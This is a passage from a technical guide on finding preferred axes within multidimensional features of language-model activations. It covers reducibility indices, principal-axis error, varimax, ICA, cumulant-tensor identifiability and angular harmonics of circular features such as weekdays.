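for every unit vector w. In other words, no combination of the coefficients has lower entropy than the weighted average of their own entropies. ICA looks for the rotation that minimises the sum of its outputs' entropies. If every part meets the condition, combining coefficients from different parts cannot reduce this sum. The coordinates of the true parts are then among ICA's optimal solutions, and only the grouping is left to find.

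Round parts meet the condition with equality because all their projections have the same entropy. Stretched round parts meet it after rescaling. A two-dimensional part meets it if its distribution looks the same after a quarter turn. The direction at right angles to the lowest-entropy direction then has the same entropy, and the two form a suitable frame. Twelve evenly spaced months, slightly blurred so that they have a density, pass this test because 12 is divisible by 4. Seven evenly spaced weekdays do not, so the theorem gives no such guarantee for them.

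### Reducible features in language models

Engels and colleagues wanted to know which multidimensional features of a language model are more than bundles of simpler ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature f *reducible* if a rotation R and a shift c turn it into two lower-dimensional pieces, (a, b) = Rf + c, that meet at least one of two conditions. The feature is *separable* if a and b are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). It is a *mixture* if

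p(a, b) = w p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1,

where δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0 and the two distributions on the right do not overlap. In a plane, this means that a fraction w of the points lie on a line and the rest lie off it. All probabilities refer only to inputs on which the feature is active.

Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of a place, assuming the two are independent. The two numbers often occur together, but they describe separate properties. Their example of a mixture is a *one-hot* code for dog breeds, in which each breed has its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that breed and 0 for the others.

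The one-hot code is reducible by Engels and colleagues' definition but irreducible by Theis's. With three equally likely breeds, the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form a triangle in a plane. A line through two of the corners contains two-thirds of the points, so the feature is a mixture. But two independent coefficients that both vary must produce at least four combinations of values, and the triangle has only three points, so no choice of axes, perpendicular or not, makes the two coefficients independent. With n breeds, the points are the corners of a *simplex*, which is irreducible in Theis's sense for every n by a similar count.

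The definitions disagree in the opposite direction when two independent features lie at an oblique angle. If their coefficients are uniform, the data fill a parallelogram. Theis allows any invertible map, so the parallelogram splits into two parts. Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and shifts, which cannot turn a slanted parallelogram into a rectangle, so they count it as irreducible. An analyst who reports that a block is irreducible should therefore say which definition applies. Theis's definition is better for testing whether two quantities vary independently. For mutually exclusive categories, the mixture condition is more useful because it tests whether the categories never occur together.

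### Two indices of reducibility

Real features rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. Their *separability index* is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where the minimum is over all rotations. I is the *mutual information*, the average of log[p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))], which is zero exactly when a and b are independent. Despite its name, a high index means that the feature is hard to separate.

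For a cloud of points in a plane, Engels and colleagues subtract the mean and rescale the points to a standard size. They then rotate the points by 1,000 different angles. At each angle, they sort the points into a 40 × 40 grid and compute the mutual information between the two coordinates from the fraction of points in each cell. The index is the lowest value they find.

The *ε-mixture index* is

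M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where the maximum is over all directions v and shifts c. In a plane, it is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a line. The half-width of the band is ε times the root-mean-square distance of the points from that line, and Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. They replace the sharp edges of the band with soft ones, find the best band by 10,000 steps of gradient descent, and sharpen the edges as the search proceeds. On artificial data, the index was 64% for a feature designed to be a mixture and 18% for an irreducible one.

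For comparison, a standard Gaussian scores about 8%, a uniform ring about 22% and the triangle of three breeds 67%. The ring scores more than the Gaussian because a band along its edge contains a whole arc. An idealised weekday feature, with seven equally likely points on a ring, scores 29% because a line can pass through any two of them. Under the exact definition, this makes the feature a mixture, although hardly anyone would describe Monday and Thursday as a separate one-dimensional feature. The index avoids this problem by measuring the degree of reducibility, but the analyst then has to choose a threshold.

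### Searching a model for irreducible blocks

Before computing either index, the analyst needs candidate blocks. Engels and colleagues find them by clustering similar SAE directions, since directions spread around a circle's plane often end up in the same cluster. For each cluster, they rebuild the activations from that cluster's directions alone, leaving out inputs on which none of those directions is active. They then apply PCA to the rebuilt points and look for irreducible shapes.

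In a test with artificial data, each point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, and the method recovered both circles almost exactly. Engels and colleagues then grouped about 25,000 directions from one layer of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. They computed both indices in up to four planes per cluster, spanned by principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on, and averaged the results. This takes much less computation than searching all rotations of a larger block, but it can miss structure that doesn't appear in any of these planes.

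They ranked the clusters by the product of S and 1 − M_ε, which is high for features that are neither separable nor mixtures. They had already picked out three circular features by eye. For two of these features, ranking the clusters on each index separately and taking the worse of the two ranks gave a similar result.

| Circular feature in GPT-2 | Rank by product, out of 1,000 | Rank by worse index |
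|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 9 | 8 |
| Years of the 20th century | 15 | 12 |
| Months of the year | 28 | 105 |

The weekday cluster therefore looks much less reducible than a typical cluster, whichever ranking one uses. The result for months depends more on how one combines the indices. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 Mistral 7B clusters by eye and found circles for weekdays and months, but no other obviously interesting features that were clearly irreducible. They do not know whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them.

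### Reading the sweep over angles

The separability index keeps only the lowest mutual information over all rotation angles, but the full curve also helps in choosing axes. If the curve is flat, mutual information doesn't favor any pair of axes. If it dips at some angle, the axes at that angle are candidates for a preferred basis. The curve repeats every quarter turn, because a quarter turn only swaps the two axes and flips a sign.

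| Cloud of points | Mutual information as the axes turn | What an analyst may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | flat at zero | independent coefficients in every frame, no preferred axes |
| Slightly blurred uniform ring | flat above zero | irreducible, no preferred axes |
| Evenly filled square | dips to zero once per quarter turn | independent coefficients along the sides |
| Slightly blurred ring of seven points | same pattern seven times per quarter turn | at best a list of equivalent frames |
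| Irregular irreducible cloud | may dip, but stays above zero | axes of least dependence, not independent features |

A dip shows which axes suit one particular criterion. For the four equally likely points (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2), the mutual information between the coefficients is 1 bit in the original frame, because if one coefficient is zero the other cannot be. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the points (±1, ±1), whose coefficients are independent, so the mutual information is zero. At every angle in between it is 2 bits. The 45-degree frame is therefore best for independence, but the original frame is best for the mixture condition and for sparsity, because only one coefficient is non-zero at a time.

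Chance can also produce dips. When only a few thousand points are spread over the 1,600 cells of a 40 × 40 grid, the estimated mutual information is above zero even for independent coefficients, and it varies as the axes turn. To see how much variation to expect from a round cloud, an analyst can keep each point's distance from the centre, give it a new random angle, and repeat the sweep many times. If the dip in the real data is no deeper than the dips in these randomised copies, it is not evidence of preferred axes. To test whether a dip reaches zero, the analyst can turn the axes to the angle of the dip and compare the estimate there with the estimate after shuffling one coefficient among the points. Shuffling breaks any dependence between the coefficients, so the second estimate shows how much mutual information to expect from independent coefficients.

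## Look for axes in unequal variances and non-Gaussian coefficients

The simplest evidence for axes inside a block is that the points spread further in one direction than in another. When the variances all differ, PCA fixes the axes up to sign. But sample variances almost always differ by chance, so an analyst needs to know how far off the PCA axes could be.

### How accurate principal axes are

Suppose a plane has true axes along which the coefficients are uncorrelated, with variances λ₁ and λ₂. In a sample of n points the coefficients will have some small covariance c by chance, which tilts the estimated first axis by about c/(λ₁ − λ₂) radians. For Gaussian data the standard error of c is √(λ₁λ₂/n), so the standard error of the angle is

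√(λ₁λ₂/n) / |λ₁ − λ₂|.

| Variances | Error with 1,000 points | Points needed for an error of 1 degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2.6° | 6,600 |
| 1.5 and 1 | 4.4° | 20,000 |
| 1.1 and 1 | 19° | 360,000 |

With variances of 1.1 and 1, two standard errors either side of the estimate cover 76 of the 180 degrees in which the axis could lie. The formula is only accurate for small angles, so the real uncertainty may be larger. Activations from neighbouring words are correlated, so the effective n is smaller than the number of points.

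The formula becomes misleading when the variances are nearly equal. In *Testing for Principal Component Directions under Weak Identifiability*, Paindaveine, Remy and Verdebout (2017) study a standard 1963 test of whether the first principal axis points in a proposed direction. In a plane, the test compares the angle between the proposed and estimated axes with the error the formula gives for the sample variances. They show that the test rejects the correct axis far too often when the ratio of the variances is within about 1/√n of 1, which is about 3% for 1,000 points.

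For example, in a perfectly round Gaussian plane, the sample variances along the two estimated axes still differ by chance, typically by about 0.07 if the true variance is 1 and n is 1,000. The formula turns this gap into an error of about 24 degrees, although the estimated axis is equally likely to point in any direction. A 5% test based on the formula rejects an axis chosen in advance about a third of the time, even though no axis is more correct than another. Paindaveine and colleagues recommend a different test, which in a plane only checks whether the coefficients along the proposed axis and at right angles to it are uncorrelated. On round data, it accepts any proposed axis about 95% of the time, as a 5% test should.

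Heavy tails make the axes even harder to estimate. *Sign tests for weak principal directions* (2018) points out that tests based on the sample covariance cannot handle heavy tails and are very sensitive to outliers, and develops tests that use only each point's direction from the centre. For a stretched round distribution with kurtosis κ along every line, the angular error of axes estimated from the sample covariance is √(κ/3) times the Gaussian value, so a kurtosis of 15 more than doubles it.

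### What a difference in variance means

Whitening a block sets every variance to 1, so an analyst can no longer tell whether the block had a long axis. Analysts should record the variances before whitening.

Even a real difference in variance may come from the text rather than from how the network represents the feature. In the idealised weekday feature, equal frequencies give a variance of 0.5 in every direction. If Monday occurs three times as often as each of the other days, the variance becomes 0.56 along the line through Monday and 0.39 at right angles to it. PCA will then find a "Monday axis", and more data will only locate it more precisely. But the seven points are still in the same positions, and giving each day equal weight makes the axis disappear. For a feature with a few known values, this reweighting is easy and worth doing before interpreting the principal axes.

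Variance is also a poor guide to meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that much of the interesting information in activations depends on context and that variance alone cannot capture it. It cites a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at both detecting concepts and steering models.

### The factor-rotation problem

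Psychologists faced the same ambiguity in the 1930s when they tried to explain scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities, or factors. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, give the example of an exam whose results are roughly two-dimensional. After a suitable rotation, one axis might measure linguistic ability and the other mathematical ability. But every rotation fits the scores equally well, and Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that if the factors are Gaussian, no method can identify the right one from the data. Many statisticians concluded that interpreting rotated factors was a mistake.

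The same problem arises in language models. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits a factor model in each region of activation space, breaking activations down into thousands of small subspaces. The paper notes that each factor model determines a subspace, but the meaning of the individual axes depends on an extra convention about rotation.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that leaves the fewest non-zero coefficients, which he called *simple structure*. To check a solution, he plotted the coefficients two at a time and looked for "radial streaks", points lying along two lines through the origin, with many near the origin and few between the lines. If the plot has such streaks, the axes should run along them.

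Thurstone rotated his factors by hand. In 1958 Henry Kaiser published *varimax*, which replaces the judgement by eye with a formula. For rotated coefficients y = Qz, varimax chooses the rotation Q that maximises

v(Q) = Σᵢ ( E[yᵢ⁴] − E[yᵢ²]² ).

Each term is the variance of a squared coefficient, which is large if the coefficient is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. For white data, E[yᵢ²] is 1 in every frame, so varimax maximises the sum of the kurtoses. For four equally likely points at (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2), v is 2 in the original frame and 0 after a 45-degree rotation. Varimax therefore gives the original, sparse frame, whereas minimising mutual information gives the 45-degree frame.

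### When varimax recovers the right axes

By the Herschel–Maxwell theorem, independent non-Gaussian factors cannot have a rotationally symmetric joint distribution, so a method that uses more than the covariance may be able to find their axes. Rohe and Zeng show that varimax, besides making tables easier to read, is such a method. They prove that it recovers the true axes, up to order and sign, in the limit of unlimited data if the factors are independent, have equal variances and are all *leptokurtic* (kurtosis above 3).

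The proof rests on a short calculation. Let the coefficients z₁, …, z_b be independent, with mean zero, variance 1 and kurtoses κ₁, …, κ_b. After a rotation Q, the sum of the kurtoses is

3b + Σⱼ (κⱼ − 3) Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ⁴.

The squares in each column of Q add up to 1, so the fourth powers add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 only if the column has a single non-zero entry. So if every κⱼ is above 3, the whole expression is largest exactly when Q is a signed permutation.

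Rohe and Zeng illustrate the method on 300,000 *New York Times* articles, recording which of 102,660 words appeared in each. Plots of the eight main principal components had radial streaks at various angles to the axes, and varimax rotated the axes to align with the streaks. The streaks were there before the rotation, so they are better evidence for the axes than any label attached afterwards.

A more recent paper, *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (Huang and Gu, 2026), applies varimax to language models' benchmark answers rather than their activations. It fits a three-factor model to the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions, then rotates the factors. Questions from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, depended mainly on the first factor. Two commonsense benchmarks dominated the second, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, dominated the third. The factor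 model was not given these groupings, so their agreement with the axes is independent support for the rotation.

### A square, and the wrong answer from varimax

The requirement of high kurtosis matters. Take two independent coefficients, each uniform between −√3 and √3 so that its variance is 1. The points fill a square, and its sides give the obvious axes. A uniform variable has a kurtosis of 1.8, or an *excess kurtosis* (kurtosis minus 3) of −1.2. Along a direction at angle φ to the first axis, the excess kurtosis is

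−1.2(cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ) = −1.2(3 + cos 4φ)/4.

| Angle φ | Excess kurtosis | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.2 | 1.8 |
| 22.5° | −0.9 | 2.1 |
| 45° | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| 90° | −1.2 | 1.8 |

Kurtosis is highest along the diagonals, so varimax returns them. The data contain clear evidence for the sides of the square, but here an analyst has to minimise kurtosis to find the sides.

If one coefficient has an excess kurtosis of +1 and the other −1, their sum is zero in every frame, so varimax cannot distinguish between frames. Looking for the directions with the largest absolute excess kurtosis avoids this problem. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that when the coefficients are independent with equal variances, these directions are always true axes, unless every coefficient has zero excess kurtosis. In a plane, finding one axis also determines the other.

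Zero excess kurtosis does not imply a Gaussian distribution. Forré's example is a variable that equals a or −a with probability 1/6 each and is otherwise 0. Two independent copies form a grid of nine points. The grid's axes are easy to see, but the kurtosis is exactly 3 in every direction, so no criterion based on kurtosis can find them.

Kaiser suggested scaling each point to length 1 before the rotation, and Rohe and Zeng note that R's standard varimax function does this by default. Inside a planar block, the scaling moves every point onto a circle, so only its angle remains. For independent coefficients with density proportional to 1/(1 + x⁴), the angles are uniform, so the scaling erases all the evidence for the axes. An analyst looking for axes within a single block should turn this option off.

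### How many points varimax needs

The accuracy of the axes depends on how far the kurtosis is from 3. For two independent coefficients with the same symmetric distribution, which is close to Gaussian, the standard error of the angle is about

√(3/n) / |κ − 3|.

This resembles the formula for principal axes, with the excess kurtosis in place of the difference in variance. With 1,000 points and an excess kurtosis of 0.5, the error is about 6 degrees. At 0.1 the formula gives 31 degrees, which is little better than choosing at random, since no direction is more than 45 degrees from the nearest axis. For the uniform square, which is far from Gaussian, a version of the calculation that uses the exact sixth moment gives an error of only 0.8 degrees. (In that case the analyst minimises the criterion.)

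Larger blocks need more data. In a published comment on Rohe and Zeng's paper, Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, considered k independent factors with the same kurtosis κ > 3, symmetric third moments and light tails. They proved that varimax recovers the rotation if n is at least of the order of the larger of

k log n/(κ − 3)² and k² log² n/(κ − 3).

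If n is at most of order k², varimax almost certainly fails as k grows.

With too few points, the criterion fails because a rotation can fit individual points. A typical point in k dimensions has length about √k, so turning an axis towards it produces a coefficient of about √k, whose fourth power is k². One rotation can turn about half of the k axes towards points in this way, which adds a total of order k³ to the criterion. The true frame's advantage is only of order nk, so when n is much smaller than k², the rotation fitted to individual points scores higher. For a block with 70 dimensions, k² is 4,900, so a few thousand points may well be too few. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so 4,900 is only an order of magnitude, not a recommended sample size.

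### Why independence fixes the axes

Kurtosis is only one summary of a distribution, but Comon's theorem uses the whole distribution. By Comon's theorem, if at most one coefficient is Gaussian, only signed permutations keep the coefficients independent. Mesters and Zwiernik note that this result follows from a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the early 1950s.

By the *Darmois–Skitovich theorem*, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums must be Gaussian.

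Suppose that z and Qz both have independent coefficients. Each coefficient of Qz is a sum of z₁, …, z_b weighted by one row of Q. If column j of Q has two non-zero entries, zⱼ contributes to two independent sums, so it must be Gaussian. At most one coefficient of z is Gaussian, so every column except possibly one has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Because the columns are perpendicular, these entries all lie in different rows. That leaves only one row for the remaining column, so Q is a signed permutation.

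If a rotation in a plane mixes two independent coefficients and leaves them independent, the second derivatives of their cumulant generating functions must be equal. Since these derivatives depend on different variables, both must be constant, so both coefficients are Gaussian with the same variance. The Gaussian appears for the same reason in the argument that irreducible parts are unique.

The Darmois–Skitovich theorem doesn't require a particular kurtosis, so Comon's theorem does fix the axes of the nine-point grid. Forré also proves that adding Gaussian noise to the sources, even noise that is correlated across them, doesn't hide the axes, provided that none of the sources itself contains an independent Gaussian part. This is reassuring for feature blocks, since an estimated contribution will usually include some leftovers from the rest of the activation, although those leftovers needn't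 be Gaussian.

Independence also gives a check on the principal axes. If the coefficients are independent along some set of perpendicular axes and their variances differ, those axes must be the principal axes, because independent coefficients are uncorrelated. So if PCA and ICA both give precise answers for the same block but disagree about the axes, no perpendicular axes make the coefficients independent. The analyst should then consider oblique axes or accept that the coefficients depend on each other.

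### ICA on language-model activations

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to whole activations from the language models GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They whitened up to a million activations per layer, then searched for the rotation that made the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. They did this because a direction that responds to only a few kinds of text should have a non-Gaussian distribution, mostly near zero with occasional large values.

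On raw activations from GPT-2, the algorithm converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every activation to length 1 raised this to 8, and counting a layer as converged when about 95% of its components had stabilised raised it to 10. The directions Liu and Han found were much more non-Gaussian than random directions, and also more non-Gaussian than the dictionary directions of publicly released SAEs. These directions also worked better than PCA's for detecting concepts from a few coordinates at a time. So non-Gaussianity seems to be a better guide than variance to directions that people can interpret.

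This is good evidence that activation space as a whole has preferred directions, but weaker evidence about the axes of any one multidimensional block. ICA must return a full set of perpendicular axes in the whitened space, so it picks axes even for a plane in which all directions are equally non-Gaussian. A random direction in a large activation space mixes many features and therefore tends to look Gaussian. Any direction inside a circular feature will look clearly less Gaussian than that. To test an axis of a block, the analyst has to compare it with other directions in the same block.

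### Relaxing independence

Features that occur together are often dependent even when they have sensible axes. For example, two coefficients may both become larger in passages that express their shared topic strongly. If the ηᵢ are independent and τ is a shared random strength, the coefficients zᵢ = τηᵢ are uncorrelated, but their sizes rise and fall together. Comon's theorem doesn't apply because the coefficients are dependent. Mesters and Zwiernik, and later Ribot and colleagues, worked out which weaker assumptions are enough to identify the axes.

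They express these assumptions through *cumulant tensors*, which generalise the covariance matrix. For coefficients with mean zero, the third-order tensor has entries Tᵢⱼₖ = E[zᵢzⱼzₖ]. The fourth-order entries are E[zᵢzⱼzₖzₗ] minus the value that a Gaussian with the same covariance would give. If the first coefficient has variance 1, T₁₁₁₁ is its excess kurtosis.

A tensor is *diagonal* if an entry can be non-zero only when all its indices are the same. Full independence makes the tensors of every order diagonal, but one order is enough to identify the axes. Mesters and Zwiernik show that if the tensor of some order r ≥ 3 is diagonal, with at most one zero on the diagonal, then only signed permutations keep it diagonal. Coefficients that share a strength τ are dependent, but their third-order tensor is still diagonal, so their axes are identifiable if they are skewed.

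For r = 2 the tensor is the covariance matrix, and the condition is stricter, because its diagonal entries must all differ. The proof explains the difference. If a rotation mixes coefficients j and k and the tensor stays diagonal, then

Tⱼ…ⱼ xⱼ^(r−2) = Tₖ…ₖ xₖ^(r−2)

for all values of the variables xⱼ and xₖ. When r = 2 the variables drop out, so two equal variances satisfy the equation. When r ≥ 3 the two sides depend on different variables and can agree only if both entries are zero. Equal variances therefore hide the axes, while equal skewnesses do not unless they are zero.

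The third-order cumulants of symmetric coefficients are zero, and a shared strength makes the fourth-order tensor non-diagonal. For this case Mesters and Zwiernik use *reflection-invariant* tensors, whose entries can be non-zero only if every index appears an even number of times, so T₁₁₂₂ may be non-zero but T₁₁₁₂ must be zero. At fourth order, the axes are identifiable if the sums Σᵢ Tᵢᵢⱼⱼ are different for each j. In a plane, this condition requires the two coefficients to have different fourth cumulants. If they share a single strength τ, it requires the underlying ηᵢ to have different kurtoses.

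### The limit: pairwise mean independence

The weakest assumption of this kind is pairwise mean independence, which means that knowing one coefficient doesn't change the expected value of another. Under this assumption, every cumulant tensor entry of the form Tᵢⱼ…ⱼ is zero, where i appears once and j fills the other places. At third order, the axes are identifiable exactly when at most one coefficient has a third cumulant of zero. At fourth order, the fourth cumulants must all be different.

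In a plane, the fourth-order condition has a simple geometric explanation. Let f(φ) be the excess kurtosis of white data along angle φ. The slope of this curve is 4T₁₁₁₂ at the first axis and −4T₁₂₂₂ at the second, so pairwise mean independence makes the curve level at both. Any such curve has the form

f(φ) = A + B cos 2φ + C cos 4φ.

The excess kurtoses along the two axes are f(0°) and f(90°), which differ by 2B. If B is not zero, the axes are the only perpendicular pair of directions where the curve has zero slope at both. If B is zero but C is not, the slope is also zero at 45° and 135°, so there are two candidate frames. If B and C are both zero, the curve is flat and gives no information about the axes.

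The uniform square is the middle case, with B = 0 and C = −0.3. Both its sides and its diagonals give mean-independent coefficients. If we know how far a point lies along one diagonal, its position along the other is still equally likely to be positive or negative, so the expected value is zero. Ribot and colleagues use this example to show that a distribution can be far from round and still not have unique axes under their assumption. Full independence rules out the diagonals, because a point near a corner on one diagonal must have a coefficient near zero along the other.

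The same curve shows why the assumption can't be weakened further, which Ribot and colleagues proved in general. If we drop one of the two conditions in the plane, the curve needs to be level at only one of the axes, so any peak or trough qualifies. Unless the curve is flat, it has at least one of each, and in general they are not at right angles, so they give different frames.

| What the analyst assumes about the coefficients | What else must hold for unique axes |
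|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | all variances differ |
| Independent | at most one is Gaussian |
| Diagonal tensor of one order r ≥ 3 | at most one diagonal entry is zero |
| Reflection-invariant fourth-order tensor | the sums Σᵢ Tᵢᵢⱼⱼ all differ |
| Pairwise mean independent, using third order | at most one third cumulant is zero |
| Pairwise mean independent, using fourth order | all fourth cumulants differ |
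| Mean independent for all ordered pairs but one | generally no condition is enough |

In the table, "unique" means that the perpendicular axes are determined up to their order and sign. The conditions for mean independence become much more complicated from the fifth order on, and nobody has worked them out for every order.

To find the axes, Ribot and colleagues whiten the data, estimate the fourth-order tensor, and search for the rotation that minimises the sum of the squared entries Tᵢⱼⱼⱼ. In their simulations, this could give more stable estimates than methods that enforce full independence. The method is worth trying if an analyst suspects a shared strength, but the analyst should first check that the estimated fourth cumulants are clearly different. If they are close, the search may return the wrong axes, such as the diagonals of a square instead of its sides.

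### Two kurtosis traps

A distribution can be strongly non-Gaussian and have no preferred axes. On a uniform ring of radius 1, the coefficient along any direction is the cosine of a uniform angle. Its mean square is 1/2 and its mean fourth power is 3/8, so its kurtosis is (3/8)/(1/2)² = 1.5. This is further from the Gaussian value of 3 than the uniform square's 1.8. The ring's coefficients are also mean independent, but the kurtosis and the mean independence are the same in every frame. The ring is the case B = C = 0, in which the kurtosis curve is flat.

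Non-Gaussianity is therefore evidence for particular axes only if it changes with direction. Reporting only that the first axis has a kurtosis of 1.5, far from Gaussian, gives no reason to choose that axis, because every other direction may have the same kurtosis. Thurstone wrote that a similar figure, with points evenly spread inside a circle, "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn", unless someone finds an interpretation that seems right.

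The second trap is harder to notice because it looks like the sparsity that interpretability researchers expect to find. Most features are inactive on most inputs. Suppose the ring is active on 10% of inputs and the coefficients are (0, 0) on the rest. Its mean square and mean fourth power along any direction both fall to a tenth of their former values, so the kurtosis is

(0.1 × 3/8) / (0.1 × 1/2)² = 15.

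In general, a ring that is active on a fraction p of inputs has a kurtosis of 1.5/p. Switching the block off some of the time raised its kurtosis from well below 3 to far above it without creating any axes, because the switch changes only the points' distances from the centre and leaves the distribution round.

Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable which is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic. They use this to explain why Thurstone's search for sparse factors worked. The ring that is active 10% of the time meets this condition in every direction, but it fails their other requirement, independence, because both coefficients switch on together. The varimax criterion is the same at every rotation of the ring, so the axes it returns are arbitrary. An analyst who checks only for sparsity and high kurtosis would miss this.

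For comparison, suppose two independent coefficients are each active 10% of the time and, when active, are equally likely to be 1 or −1.

| | Ring active on 10% of inputs | Two independent coefficients, each active on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis along the first axis | 15 | 10 |
| Kurtosis at 45 degrees | 15 | 6.5 |
| First axis, active inputs only | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| At 45 degrees, active inputs only | 1.5 | 1.2 |

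The ring has the higher kurtosis, but only the independent coefficients have axes. Excluding inputs where the whole block is inactive removes most of the kurtosis in both cases. The remaining kurtosis still varies with direction for the independent coefficients and is still the same in every direction for the ring.

The same mistake is possible whenever a method searches for high kurtosis. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) looks for interpretable directions by rotating a neuron's weight vector until its scores across the model's vocabulary have high kurtosis. The method also penalises directions that are too far from the original weights, so that the search doesn't end at an arbitrary direction with high kurtosis. A feature block has no such reference direction unless the analyst gets one from something other than the distribution.

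An analyst can plot kurtosis against angle within a block, first for all inputs and then only for those that activate the block. Randomised copies like those used in the mutual information sweep show how much the curve would vary by chance. If the real curve varies no more than the randomised ones, even high kurtosis gives no reason to prefer any axis.

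## Work out what a ring or cycle of points determines

Kurtosis cannot single out axes inside a uniform ring. The days of the week, however, occupy only seven points on their ring, so most rotations detectably change which positions are occupied. The angles of the points determine which rotations remain undetectable.

### The harmonic rule

Suppose every point in a planar block lies on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, at some angle θ. The kth *angular harmonic* of the distribution is

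c_k = E[exp(ikθ)] = E[cos kθ] + i E[sin kθ].

For k = 1 this complex number is the average position of the points, and for k = 7 it is their average position after multiplying every angle by 7. Statisticians also call the harmonics *trigonometric moments*. *Stochastic Expansions Including Random Inputs on the Unit Circle* (2018) notes that together they determine any distribution on the circle.

A proper rotation by an angle α adds α to every θ, which multiplies each c_k by exp(ikα). The rotation is undetectable if every harmonic stays the same. Harmonics that are zero stay zero for any α, while a non-zero c_k stays the same only if kα is an integer multiple of 2π.

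Let g be the greatest common divisor of all k ≥ 1 for which c_k is not zero. The undetectable turns are exactly the multiples of 360/g degrees. Every such k is a multiple of g, so these turns leave all the harmonics unchanged. Conversely, if a turn α is undetectable, kα is a whole number of full turns for every such k. Adding and subtracting multiples of these k can produce g (for example, 3 − 2 = 1), so gα is also a whole number of full turns. If c_k is zero for every k ≥ 1, the distribution is uniform and every turn is undetectable.

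*What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026) proves a version of this rule for any compact group of transformations, with matrices in place of the factors exp(ikα).

| Distribution of angles | Orders of the non-zero harmonics | g | Turns that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform ring | none | – | all |
| Evenly filled half-circle | 1, 3, 5, … | 1 | only the identity |
| One Gaussian peak | 1, 2, 3, … | 1 | only the identity |
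| Seven evenly spaced days, equally frequent | 7, 14, 21, … | 7 | 7 |
| The same, with Monday three times as frequent | 1, 2, 3, … | 1 | only the identity |
| Twelve months, with every third month more frequent | 4, 8, 12, … | 4 | 4 |
| Density proportional to 1 + 0.4 cos 2θ + 0.4 cos 3θ | 2, 3 | 1 | only the identity |

The last row shows why the rule must use the greatest common divisor rather than the lowest non-zero order. A half turn preserves the cos 2θ term but flips the sign of the cos 3θ term, and a third of a turn preserves only the cos 3θ term.

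Because 7 is prime, seven evenly spaced points can only have g = 1 or g = 7, so any difference in frequency between the days removes every turn except the identity. If Monday is three times as frequent as each other day, c₁ has length 2/9, or about 0.22. Weighting the days equally removes this asymmetry, as it does the "Monday axis" that PCA finds in such data. Twelve months can lose only part of their symmetry. Uneven spacing also usually removes every turn except the identity.

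If the points lie at different distances from the origin, an analyst has to compute the harmonics separately at each distance, because contributions from different distances can cancel in the total. In the earlier example with densities proportional to 1/(1 + x⁴), the fourth harmonic is positive far from the origin and negative close to it.

### Reflections depend on the phases

A reflection in the line at angle β sends θ to 2β − θ. Let φ_k be the angle, or *phase*, of c_k. The reflection is undetectable exactly when φ_k − kβ is a multiple of 180 degrees for every non-zero harmonic. This condition depends on the phases of the non-zero harmonics, not their lengths. A non-uniform distribution has either no undetectable reflections or exactly g of them, since combining one with each of the g undetectable turns gives them all.

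*Bayesian tests of symmetry for the generalized von Mises distribution* (2021) works this out for densities proportional to

exp(κ₁ cos(θ − μ₁) + κ₂ cos 2(θ − μ₂)).

Such a density has a mirror line only if μ₁ and μ₂ differ by a multiple of 90 degrees, so it generally has none when the phases of the two harmonics are unrelated.

A regular polygon with equal weights has as many mirror lines as turns, so the 14 rotations of the idealised week are seven turns and seven reflections. A pinwheel has turns but no mirror lines. One example has three equally heavy points at the corners of an equilateral triangle and, 20 degrees clockwise of each, a point with half the weight. The phases of c₃ and c₆ are then −19.1 and −30 degrees. A mirror line would require φ₆ to equal 2φ₃, up to a multiple of 180 degrees, but 2φ₃ is −38.2 degrees. The data therefore fix the direction, clockwise or anticlockwise,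 but leave three possible starting points.

In *Distribution-Free Symmetry Detection in Multi-Reference Alignment at Low SNR*, Sharon and Xu (2026) study a harder version of the problem, motivated by molecular imaging. They observe noisy copies of a signal, a list of d numbers arranged round a circle, and each copy is shifted by an unknown amount and perhaps reflected. If the signal repeats m times per turn, only the Fourier coefficients whose order is a multiple of m can be non-zero. Shifts do not change the magnitudes of the coefficients, so second-order statistics are enough to find m. Reflection symmetry is harder to detect, because the unknown shifts scramble the phases. Third- or fourth-order statistics are enough for typical signals, but some signals need statistics of order at least d/m. An analyst studying one feature block has an easier task, because all the points already lie in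 one plane and their phases can be compared directly.

### Polygons look round to low-order moments

On a ring of radius 1, the coefficient along the direction φ is cos(θ − φ). Its mth power expands into waves:

cosᵐ(θ − φ) = 2⁻ᵐ Σⱼ (m choose j) exp(i(m − 2j)(θ − φ)),

where j runs from 0 to m. The frequencies m − 2j lie between −m and m. Averaging over the corners of a regular n-gon removes every frequency that is not a multiple of n, because the corresponding terms are spread evenly round a circle and cancel.

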